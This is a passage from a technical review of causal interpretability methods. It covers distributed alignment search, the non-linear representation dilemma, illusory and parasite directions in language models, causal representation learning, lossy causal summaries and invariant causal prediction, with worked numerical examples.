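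The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable. Each DAS figure is the best of three runs, measured on the training data. The searches over neurons also tried other settings.

| Algorithm and search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
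| Both equalities, neurons closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| First equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, DAS found a perfect match, and no search over neurons came close. An algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step would also solve the task, but the low scores for that object suggest that the network does not use this algorithm. Geiger and colleagues then tried to split the subspace for the first equality into parts that store the objects, and scored 0.51. They conclude that the network stores the relation and not the objects.

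The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation split that subspace into parts that store the two words separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore holds the information needed to work out the relation. A later layer may do the comparison, so even a perfect IIA does not show that the network has already computed the variable at that point.

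In DAS, the researcher has to search manually for the number of dimensions to give each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this search by learning the boundaries of each variable's block of dimensions together with the rotation, and applies the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

### Do networks store variables along directions?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store information in linear subspaces. One reason to expect this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can read a linearly encoded variable in a single step. But the layers that write the variable are nonlinear, and Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why the encoding must be linear.

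The indirect object identification task provides good evidence for a linear encoding. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked in GPT-2 for the variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. They estimated its direction in the residual stream in two ways. The first used DAS, and swapping activations along this direction between prompts made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8 percent of cases. The second used a gradient to find the direction to which the attention of the name-mover heads is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This agreement is stronger evidence than a high DAS score alone because the gradient calculation did not use the effect of any swap.

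Other variables need more than one direction. In *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, because on a line Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. But each circle still lies in a linear subspace, a plane that DAS can isolate with a rotation, so DAS can still swap one day for another.

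Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception, in *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, to repeat a sequence. Some networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of the activations rather than their direction. As a simplified example, suppose a network stores the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. Replacing only the 3 requires separating the digits first, which no rotation can do because both lie along the same direction.

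Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, while Levy and Geva (2025) found that they encode each decimal digit separately. Feucht and colleagues (2026) report that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, so a circle in the activations does not by itself prove that the model computes with it. Linear subspaces are therefore a useful first guess, but they cannot be the only form in which networks store variables.

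### The non-linear representation dilemma

If some encodings are nonlinear, the obvious remedy is a more flexible alignment map. The definition allows this, because φ only has to be invertible. But Sutter and colleagues prove that without further limits the definition becomes empty. Under five assumptions, some alignment map matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with a perfect IIA. The assumptions are:

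1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has many more possible outputs than dimensions, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

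The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and write them into their blocks. A swap then produces a new combination of blocks, such as V₁ from one input and the rest from another. The inverse map looks up the answer that the algorithm predicts for this combination and returns activations that make the network give it. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are enough of them to use different ones for each of the countably many combinations. When nothing is swapped, the inverse map returns the original activations, and the network gives the right answer by the fifth assumption. The map therefore does all the computation involving V₁, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

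The experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as alignment maps and repeated the test with pairs of objects. Rotations gave the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues found, with a much lower IIA in the third layer. A ten-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the earlier result that the equalities are in the first layer holds only for linear encodings. On a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

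They then tested Pythia language models on identifying indirect objects, using an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, although less accurately than before training. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. All these models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

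With rotations, by contrast, IIA on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and approached 100 percent only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify counting this as evidence for linear encoding, though they find it tempting. Even a rotation sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so the rotation must have supplied part of the ability. Geiger and colleagues had also found that DAS could raise the IIA of random networks above chance once the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

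The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this and call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting. They also trained and tested alignment maps on different sets of names, and the IIA on the new names was low. Researchers should therefore test alignments on new names, new sentence patterns and, if they want to use them for robustness, new data distributions.

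This reply is only partly convincing. The maps for random networks worked on held-out examples as long as the names were familiar. A map trained on many more names might learn to recognise a repeated name in general, and it would then pass the stricter test even if the network had not learned to do so. Good generalisation therefore doesn't show whether the network or the map has learned the algorithm.

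The alternative is to limit the map, and an older debate about probes offers several ways to do this. One is to train the same kind of map on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. Others are to report accuracy together with complexity, prefer the map with the shortest description, or avoid training on labels. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate never settled on one of these, and recommend deciding case by case. A study should probably at least report a comparison with a random network of the same design, which would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer map in the Pythia experiments.

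### Illusory directions

Restricting maps to rotations avoids the theorem but can still produce misleading results. Makelov and colleagues show this with a linear network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

We can also patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. With x = 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when we patch the third unit. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and converts it into activity in the dormant second unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch works through a pathway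 the network never uses.

They found the same thing in GPT-2. DAS produced a direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that earlier research considered unimportant for identifying indirect objects. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average. At least three quarters of the dimensions in these activations have no effect on the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. Patching the whole set of activations slightly increased the preference for the correct name. For the residual stream direction described above, the corresponding figures were 140.7 percent, 127.5 percent and a reduction of 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream. (A reduction of over 100 percent means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

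Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of the network may include such directions. They also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components share the signal in this circuit, so one that consistently removes about half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

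Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test would also reject the third unit of the copying network, which everyone accepts as the right answer. After they remove the ignored part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it keeps only 20 percent of the effect. But the effect shrinks only because this vector is too short. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues expected this correction to make the loss larger. Even with the correction, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction also keeps its whole effect. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions.

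The copying network therefore does not settle the dispute, and the evidence from GPT-2 matters more. If the MLP layer carried the position of the name, copying all of its activations from another prompt should change the answer in the same direction as copying part of them. It did not, so the 46.7 percent does not measure anything the layer normally contributes. The result still shows how GPT-2 responds to an unusual intervention, as Wu and colleagues say, but it does not show where the model represents the name's position.

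### Parasite features

An illusion needs a direction that the network ignores. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a linear map can also join two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. One is a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and the other is a steering direction, which changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it.

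Take an imaginary rule in which a male subject requires a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule. Suppose that a model stores gender as a, with −1 for male and +1 for female, and that another coordinate b controls the verb, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. All subjects are singular, so b = −1. Now define the alignment map

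z₁ = a, z₂ = b − 2a.

The map is linear and invertible, and its inverse gives b = z₂ + 2z₁. For a male subject, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. If we copy z₁ = +1 from a sentence with a female subject and keep z₂, then b = 3 and the verb becomes plural. If we instead copy z₁ = −1 into the sentence with a female subject, then b = −5 and the verb stays singular. The swaps confirm the rule, even though a has no effect on b in the model itself.

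Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever a model has both directions and the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along the discriminative one. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. Swapping one of those coordinates was enough to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. Pure rotations had some effect but did not align consistently.

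The carry in addition is the more worrying case, because researchers might seriously look for it. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it may use an internal variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations did not reveal such a variable, but searching with the slightly richer map did, and the swaps worked well in several layers.

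Sutter and colleagues then examined the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while movement along the other changed the answer by 10. For a genuine variable, whether the subject of an ordinary sentence is singular or plural, the direction that separated the inputs was not perpendicular to the one that changed the output, and the inputs already lay in the region for the output they produce. The model hardly relies on the carry plane to add, even though swaps within it control the answer. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from the model's activations, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes.

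In another test, the same kind of map used the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. This is strong evidence against a real carrying mechanism, which should only support changes of 10.

The evidence is weaker for the carry than for gender and verb number. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature by two "causally independent" directions, but give only informal conditions for independence. Gender and verb number are unrelated by design, whereas carrying a one and adding 10 are parts of the same calculation. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that the removal test could miss a variable that matters if other components compensate for its removal (self-repair). The model may well have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

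Part of Wu and colleagues' objection does not apply to parasite features. The network may use both directions, and the patched activations may even resemble activations that occur on other inputs. The problem is that the directions are connected only in the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

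Learned directions are also suspicious because swapping one often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation vector that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the typical score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-vector patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate whether this excess comes from the network or the method.

In the linear approximation behind attribution patching, patching the whole vector has the effect w · Δ, where w is the gradient of the output score and Δ is the difference between the source and base activations. Patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

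(w · d)(d · Δ).

If we split the activations into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole vector and the direction (1, 0), along which the input changes the activations, both have an effect of 1. But the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has the larger effect because it also moves the activations 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input does not change. Any training objective that rewards a larger effect favours such a direction over the true one.

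Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models. Patching the whole vector at the last layer's output has exactly the effect of replacing the input. The usual version of DAS, applied at that output, exceeded this true effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the true effect. They then trained DAS on the same networks, from the same starting points, to match the true effect instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. The measured effect was then typically within 3 percent of the true effect.

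In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-vector patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other location. A map of where DAS succeeds would mark these locations as places where the model handles the variable. Most of the effects there were small, and the median was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess over whole-vector patching, which means that many learned directions work partly by changing the attention weights.

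The IIA does not capture some of this inflation because it records only which answer the model prefers. If patching the whole vector and patching the learned direction both produce the right answer on every test, both score 1, even if their effects differ in size. But at the last layer's output, DAS still had a significantly higher IIA than whole-vector patching in 555 of the 1,103 inflated cases.

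Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers always report the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place, and not count any effect beyond that as evidence about the network. This takes a few extra runs and no training. It would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the whole set of activations had the opposite effect. It would also have flagged the residual stream direction, whose effect of 140.7 percent exceeds the 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream, although other evidence supports that direction. An inflated effect is therefore partly an artefact, but the direction may still be right. A normal effect does not prove that the direction is right either, since the illusory direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

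## What a richer causal graph requires

Quadratic corrections, pairs of features and nonlinear alignment maps each add some nonlinearity to a linear method. A causal model that isn't restricted to linear equations needs equations that can represent any interaction, and enough information to determine both the equations and their variables.

### Counting interactions

If all causes are binary, any function of them is a weighted sum of products, with one product for every subset of the causes. For three causes, the equation is

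y = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃ + c₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃.

A structural equation that includes every interaction among three binary causes has 2³ = 8 coefficients, as many as there are combinations of inputs, while a linear equation has 4. With 20 causes, the equations have 1,048,576 and 21 coefficients, respectively.

Stopping at pairs reduces the count for 20 causes to 211, but can miss everything that matters. Take the function that equals 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Its equation is

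y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

and without the last product, the best fit to the eight cases is the constant 0.5. With 20 inputs, the same function has a nonzero coefficient for each of its 1,048,575 products. Yet a chain of 19 exclusive-or networks like the one described earlier computes it with only 38 ReLUs. A huge number of interactions may therefore just mean that the model lacks intermediate variables, although someone still has to find them.

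Gates can also make the description shorter. Let g be 0 or 1, and let

y = g·a + (1 − g)·b.

When g = 1, y copies a, and when g = 0, it copies b, so y depends on only one of a and b at a time. The usual causal graph correctly has arrows from g, a and b to y, but it doesn't show that the arrows from a and b are never active together. A context-specific graph shows this by labelling each arrow with the condition under which it exists. Suppose four binary gates select which of 16 binary inputs y copies. A full table for these 20 causes has 1,048,576 rows, but a context-specific description needs only 16 contexts with two cases each.

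Neural networks contain many gates, since ReLUs and attention weights both act as gates. But the saving disappears when there are too many contexts. The chained network described earlier has 20 ReLUs and 1,024 linear pieces, so it would need 1,024 linear graphs, one per context.

### Learned equations

Berrevoets, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating causal deep learning* that stronger assumptions about the form of the equations make them easier to fit but exclude more of the possible relationships. The alternative to choosing the form in advance is to let neural networks learn the equations.

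In Xia and colleagues' neural causal model, each variable has its own feedforward network, which takes the variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs. Two variables can share a noise input, which represents a hidden common cause. Xia and colleagues prove that for any SCM without loops whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers to all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions.

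Finding that model is difficult, as two SCMs for a pair of binary variables illustrate. In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X but flips the value with probability 0.1. Model B swaps the roles of X and Y.

| Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y = 1 when we observe X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y = 1 when we set X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two models predict different results for the intervention, yet no amount of observational data can distinguish them. Xia and colleagues prove a version of the causal hierarchy theorem for neural models, which shows that this is typical. For almost every SCM, meaning all but a set of measure zero, some neural causal model matches all the observations but gets some intervention wrong. Using a bigger network or more observational data does not help.

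Xia and colleagues therefore build an assumed causal graph into the model. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, the answer in the example is 0.9. If a hidden common cause is possible, the same observations are consistent with any answer from 0.45 to 0.95. The answer is 0.45 if everyone with X = 0 would have had Y = 0 under the intervention, and 0.95 if they would all have had Y = 1.

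A later method, described in the survey *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024), finds such ranges automatically. The method trains two neural causal models on the same data and graph, one to maximize the answer and the other to minimize it. If both models give the same answer, the data and the graph determine it.

Almost all the methods in this survey require the causal graph, or at least an order in which causes come before effects. An order requires less knowledge, but it allows an arrow from every variable to every later one. With 20 variables there are 190 arrows, many of which may be superfluous, and the extra arrows require more training and computation. One method can learn the graph itself, but its guarantee covers only two variables with no hidden common cause. Poinsot and colleagues found only five methods that can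 handle hidden common causes, and four of them require knowing which variables those causes affect.

Computing a counterfactual also requires inferring the noise values of an individual case. In the linear example with X, Z and Y, this took two subtractions. Some deep models use invertible networks, which allow an equally direct calculation. Others use a second network trained to estimate the noise, or draw noise at random and keep only the draws that reproduce the known facts. If those facts have a probability of one in a million, each usable draw takes a million attempts on average.

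### Recovering hidden variables

These methods all assume that the causal variables are known. Often the variables are hidden, and the data consist of pixels or gene measurements. Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables Z and their causal graph from observations X = f(Z), where f is the mixing function. Moran and Aragam (2025) write in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that recovering the variables and recovering the arrows between them are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

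The first problem is easiest when the variables are independent and the mixing is linear. For example, let

x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₁ − s₂.

If s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian with equal variance, x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians too, and nothing in the data shows that they are mixtures. But if s₁ and s₂ are coin flips with values 1 and −1, then x₂ is zero exactly when x₁ is not, and this dependence reveals the mixing. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) proves that ICA recovers linearly mixed variables, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

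The same theory makes it possible to find the arrows in a linear SCM from observations alone, if the noise is non-Gaussian and the graph has no loops. This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns models with unrestricted equations. Restricting the equations to linear ones excludes many relationships, but it also lets us identify a single graph from the data.

With nonlinear mixing, independence is no longer enough to identify the variables that generated the data. The mathematician Georges Darmois showed why in the early 1950s. Suppose we record people's height and weight, then replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so percentile and height are independent. Together they also determine the weight. We could instead keep each person's weight and replace their height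 by its percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs consist of independent variables and reproduce the data exactly, so we cannot use independence to determine which pair, if either, generated the data. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes how to construct infinitely many further solutions.

Extra structure, such as dependence over time or sparsity, can remove this ambiguity. If each hidden variable depends on its own past but not on the other variables, a correct solution must keep the variables independent at every time lag, which excludes many false solutions. For sparsity, Moran and Aragam discuss "anchor features", observations that depend on only one hidden variable, such as a gene that takes part in a single biological process. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) also gives conditions that require no additional observed variable such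 as time or a class label.

When the hidden variables affect one another, researchers usually need data from interventions. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) that a single dataset is not enough if the equations and the mixing are unrestricted. One could always replace the causal variables with their independent noise variables and treat the SCM as part of the mixing, which leaves a graph without arrows.

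The theorems differ in the interventions they require. A perfect intervention removes all influence of a variable's former causes, whereas a soft one may only change that influence. Soft interventions are common in genetics, where some techniques reduce a gene's activity without cutting it off from the genes that regulate it. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows soft interventions on several unknown variables at once. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) also allows interventions on several unknown variables, but only for linear models.

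| Work | Equations between hidden variables | Mixing | Data required | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of variables | Graph, and variables up to order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth invertible function | Two different perfect interventions on each variable | Graph, and variables up to order and a nonlinear change of scale |
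| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, with additive Gaussian noise | Any smooth invertible function | Number of environments grows with the number of variables and arrows | Graph, and variables up to mixing with some of their direct causes |

The linear result requires that, for any two variables, one environment includes an intervention on the first but not the second, and another includes the reverse. For 1,000 hidden variables, 13 well-chosen environments plus one without interventions can be enough, if each is measured at two noise levels. If each intervention targeted only one variable, about 1,000 environments would be needed.

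For general mixing, Ng and colleagues require the environments to differ in sufficiently many independent ways. With ten hidden variables, one of their two conditions alone requires 30 environments if the variables form a chain, and 66 if every variable affects all later ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need 20 interventional datasets for ten variables, but each must come from a perfect intervention on a single variable. For two variables, they show that one perfect intervention on each, plus data collected without interventions, is enough unless the distributions happen to match in a special way.

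Most of these theorems also assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues give error bounds for finite samples and know of only one other work that does so for this kind of problem. Both works assume linear mixing. In the other work, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### From CausalVAE to nonlinear successors

Labels for the hidden variables make the problem much easier. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds an SCM to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. In one of the paper's datasets, a lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, and the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and length. CausalVAE learns a number for each of these four concepts and a weight for each arrow between them. Changing the number for the lamp should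 then change the shadow in the reconstructed image, but changing the numbers for the shadow should not change the lamp.

The causal layer follows the linear equation

z = Aᵀz + ε,

where z contains the concepts, A the weights and ε independent Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues write that they would prefer a nonlinear SCM and chose a linear one for simplicity. They also pass the causes of each concept through a mildly nonlinear function in a later layer, because this made the results more stable. Since the images alone cannot determine the concepts, they give the model a label for each concept during training and use these labels to learn the graph as well.

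Linear equations are inadequate here because a shadow's length does not change at a constant rate with the angle of the light. A vertical pole one metre high casts a shadow of 3.73 metres when the light is 15 degrees above the horizon, 1.73 metres at 30 degrees and 1 metre at 45 degrees. Raising the light from 15 to 30 degrees therefore shortens the shadow by 2 metres, while raising it from 30 to 45 degrees shortens it by 0.73 metres, so no fixed weight on the angle is right for both changes.

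A successor called SCM-VAE uses nonlinear equations, but two papers differ on how general they are. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) writes each concept as a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise, which could represent interactions. *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami) describes a narrower form, in which a nonlinear function acts on each variable of a linear SCM separately. If that function is continuous and invertible, the model can fit the curve of the pole's shadow, but it cannot represent exclusive-or because each direct effect still has the same sign in every context.

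In *FlexCausal*, Jin, Tao and Zhai (2026) represent each concept as a vector, compute it from its causes with a neural network, and allow the noise to have almost any distribution. However, they fix the graph in advance, use labels, and assume that there are no hidden common causes. SCM-VAE also requires a known graph. Both models therefore rest on stronger assumptions about the graph than CausalVAE, which has simpler equations but learns its graph from the labels.

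Causal models that use nonlinear equations with additive noise still need labels or interventions to identify hidden variables. Such equations can be used to find the direction of arrows between observed variables, but *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that they do not guarantee a unique solution for hidden variables under general nonlinear mixing.

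### Summaries that lose information

Merging variables or values can also keep a causal graph manageable. Most definitions of causal abstraction allow this only if the merged values have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two types with opposite effects on heart disease. An intervention that raises total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies which type it raises. The linear theory of Massidda and colleagues excludes such summaries for the same reason.

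Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to keep them. In their main example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2. Of the cheap plans company A sells, 80 percent are plan 1 and 20 percent are plan 2, while company B's shares are reversed. If we record only whether a plan is cheap, the probability that a claim succeeds after we give someone a cheap plan could be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which plan they get.

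Their solution is to treat "cheap" as a random choice between the two plans, with the probabilities that each company normally uses. For company A, the probability of a successful claim is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and for company B it is 0.26. (With equally many customers at each company, as the example specifies, the average is 0.50. Xia and Bareinboim report 0.596 because they switch to weights of 0.7 and 0.3.)

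The summary needs a denser graph than the detailed model. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. In the summary, the company also needs a direct arrow to the claim, because knowing the company gives information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph contains exactly the constraints that remain valid. In a chain of five variables, if the three in the middle all lose relevant information, the rules connect every pair, which increases the number of arrows from four to ten. The graph then no longer rules out any direct effect that the order of the variables allows.

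The rules were tested on images of coloured digits. The digit influences the image, the image determines a colour label, and the summary records only whether the image is light or dark. A model with the original graph kept giving wrong answers however much data it received. With the extra arrow, the model's error fell as the data increased, and it was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

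In a second experiment, a similar method generated realistic images for interventions and counterfactuals from a representation as small as one bit. An earlier method needed 16 dimensions. One bit cannot describe an image, so the method samples the missing details from what it has learned about the data.

Such lossy summaries are less suitable for explaining a neural network. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), inputs with the same sum can give different values of y. A summary that kept only the sum would make this difference look like chance, although the network is deterministic.

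The effects in a lossy summary also depend on the mix of cases it summarizes. If company A started selling its two cheap plans equally often, the effect of a cheap plan there would fall from 0.74 to 0.50, even though neither the plans nor the handling of claims had changed. A lossy summary may therefore become inaccurate under distribution shift.

### Combinations inside the network, identification outside it

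Researchers can run any intervention inside a trained network, so the first bottleneck is the number of combinations of components to test. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At a thousand runs per second, testing every triple on one prompt takes about eight minutes. Testing every combination drawn from just 40 heads would take about 35 years, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all 144. Testing only small groups may miss important interactions, since the backup heads for identifying indirect objects matter most when all three name-mover heads are missing.

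The second bottleneck is readability. People can't make sense of a table with a million coefficients, so a useful graph has to leave things out or use better variables. Those variables have to be inferred from the activations, much as causes have to be inferred from an image, so a method that only looks for independent features in recorded activations faces the same ambiguity as nonlinear ICA. Interventions can narrow down the candidates, but only if the alignment map is restricted. Moran and Aragam note that variables can be identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely, without being interpretable, and that even a familiar concept such as size can refer to physical size, file size or population.

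The main obstacle to a richer causal graph of the data is identifying it from the available observations and experiments. Computing a million combinations in a fitted model is easy, but the results are only that model's predictions. Genetics is a favourable case because experimenters can switch off several genes at once in many batches of cells. A hospital cannot assign diseases to its patients. X-rays from five hospitals provide only five environments, far fewer than the 30 that the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires for a chain of ten hidden variables, and the hospitals may differ in ways that reveal little about the variables of interest. More flexible equations make identification harder because more models fit the same data. Researchers may therefore assume linear equations for the data because they lack the experiments to identify a richer model.

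## What linear causal models guarantee under distribution shift

If researchers assume linear equations for the causal graph of the data, they can prove how well a predictor will work in unseen environments. The proofs differ in which parts of the graph may change, and by how much.

### Why direct causes give stable predictions

Suppose we want to predict a label Y from two inputs, where

Y = X₁ + U
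X₂ = aY + W,

and X₁, U and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X₁ could be a patient's exposure to dust, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X₂ the brightness of an X-ray. The number a describes the X-ray machine and differs between hospitals.

If a = 1 in training, the best predictor is (X₁ + X₂)/2. It misses Y by (U − W)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5. A predictor that uses only the direct cause, X₁, misses Y by U, so its mean squared error is 1. Including the X-ray, X₂, lowers the error because it carries information about U.

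Now suppose a new hospital's machine reverses light and dark, so that a = −1. The error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises to 3.5. For any a, it is

((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1)/4.

The error of X₁ is still 1, because Y − X₁ equals U whatever a is. But the first predictor has a lower error when a is between about 0.38 and 2.62, so ignoring the X-ray helps only if the machines differ a lot.

The principle also holds for nonlinear equations. As Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) explain in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable except Y, because such interventions change neither the equation for Y nor its noise. This requires the noise to be independent of the direct causes, which a hidden common cause would violate. For the error to stay constant, the noise must also have the same spread for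 all values of the causes. If the disease varied more among people with high exposure, errors would be larger at a hospital in a mining town even though the causal relation was the same.

### Finding the direct causes

Invariant causal prediction, a method by Peters and colleagues, uses this principle to look for the direct causes of Y when the causal graph is unknown. It tests whether each subset of the inputs has the same relation to Y in all training environments, then returns the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. In the linear version, a subset passes if the regression coefficients and the error variance do not differ significantly between environments.

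For example, let a = 1 in the first hospital and a = −1 in the second, where exposure varies more and X₁ has a variance of 4.

| Inputs | Best predictor, hospital 1 | Best predictor, hospital 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 5) | Fails |
| X₁ | X₁ (error 1) | X₁ (error 1) | Passes |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂ | −0.83X₂ | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ | Fails |

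Only X₁ passes, so the method returns X₁. If the hospitals differed only in a, the variance of Y would be 2 in both, so the empty set would pass too. The empty set contains no inputs, so the method would return nothing. Changing an effect of Y can show that the effect is not a cause of Y, but does not help confirm the real causes.

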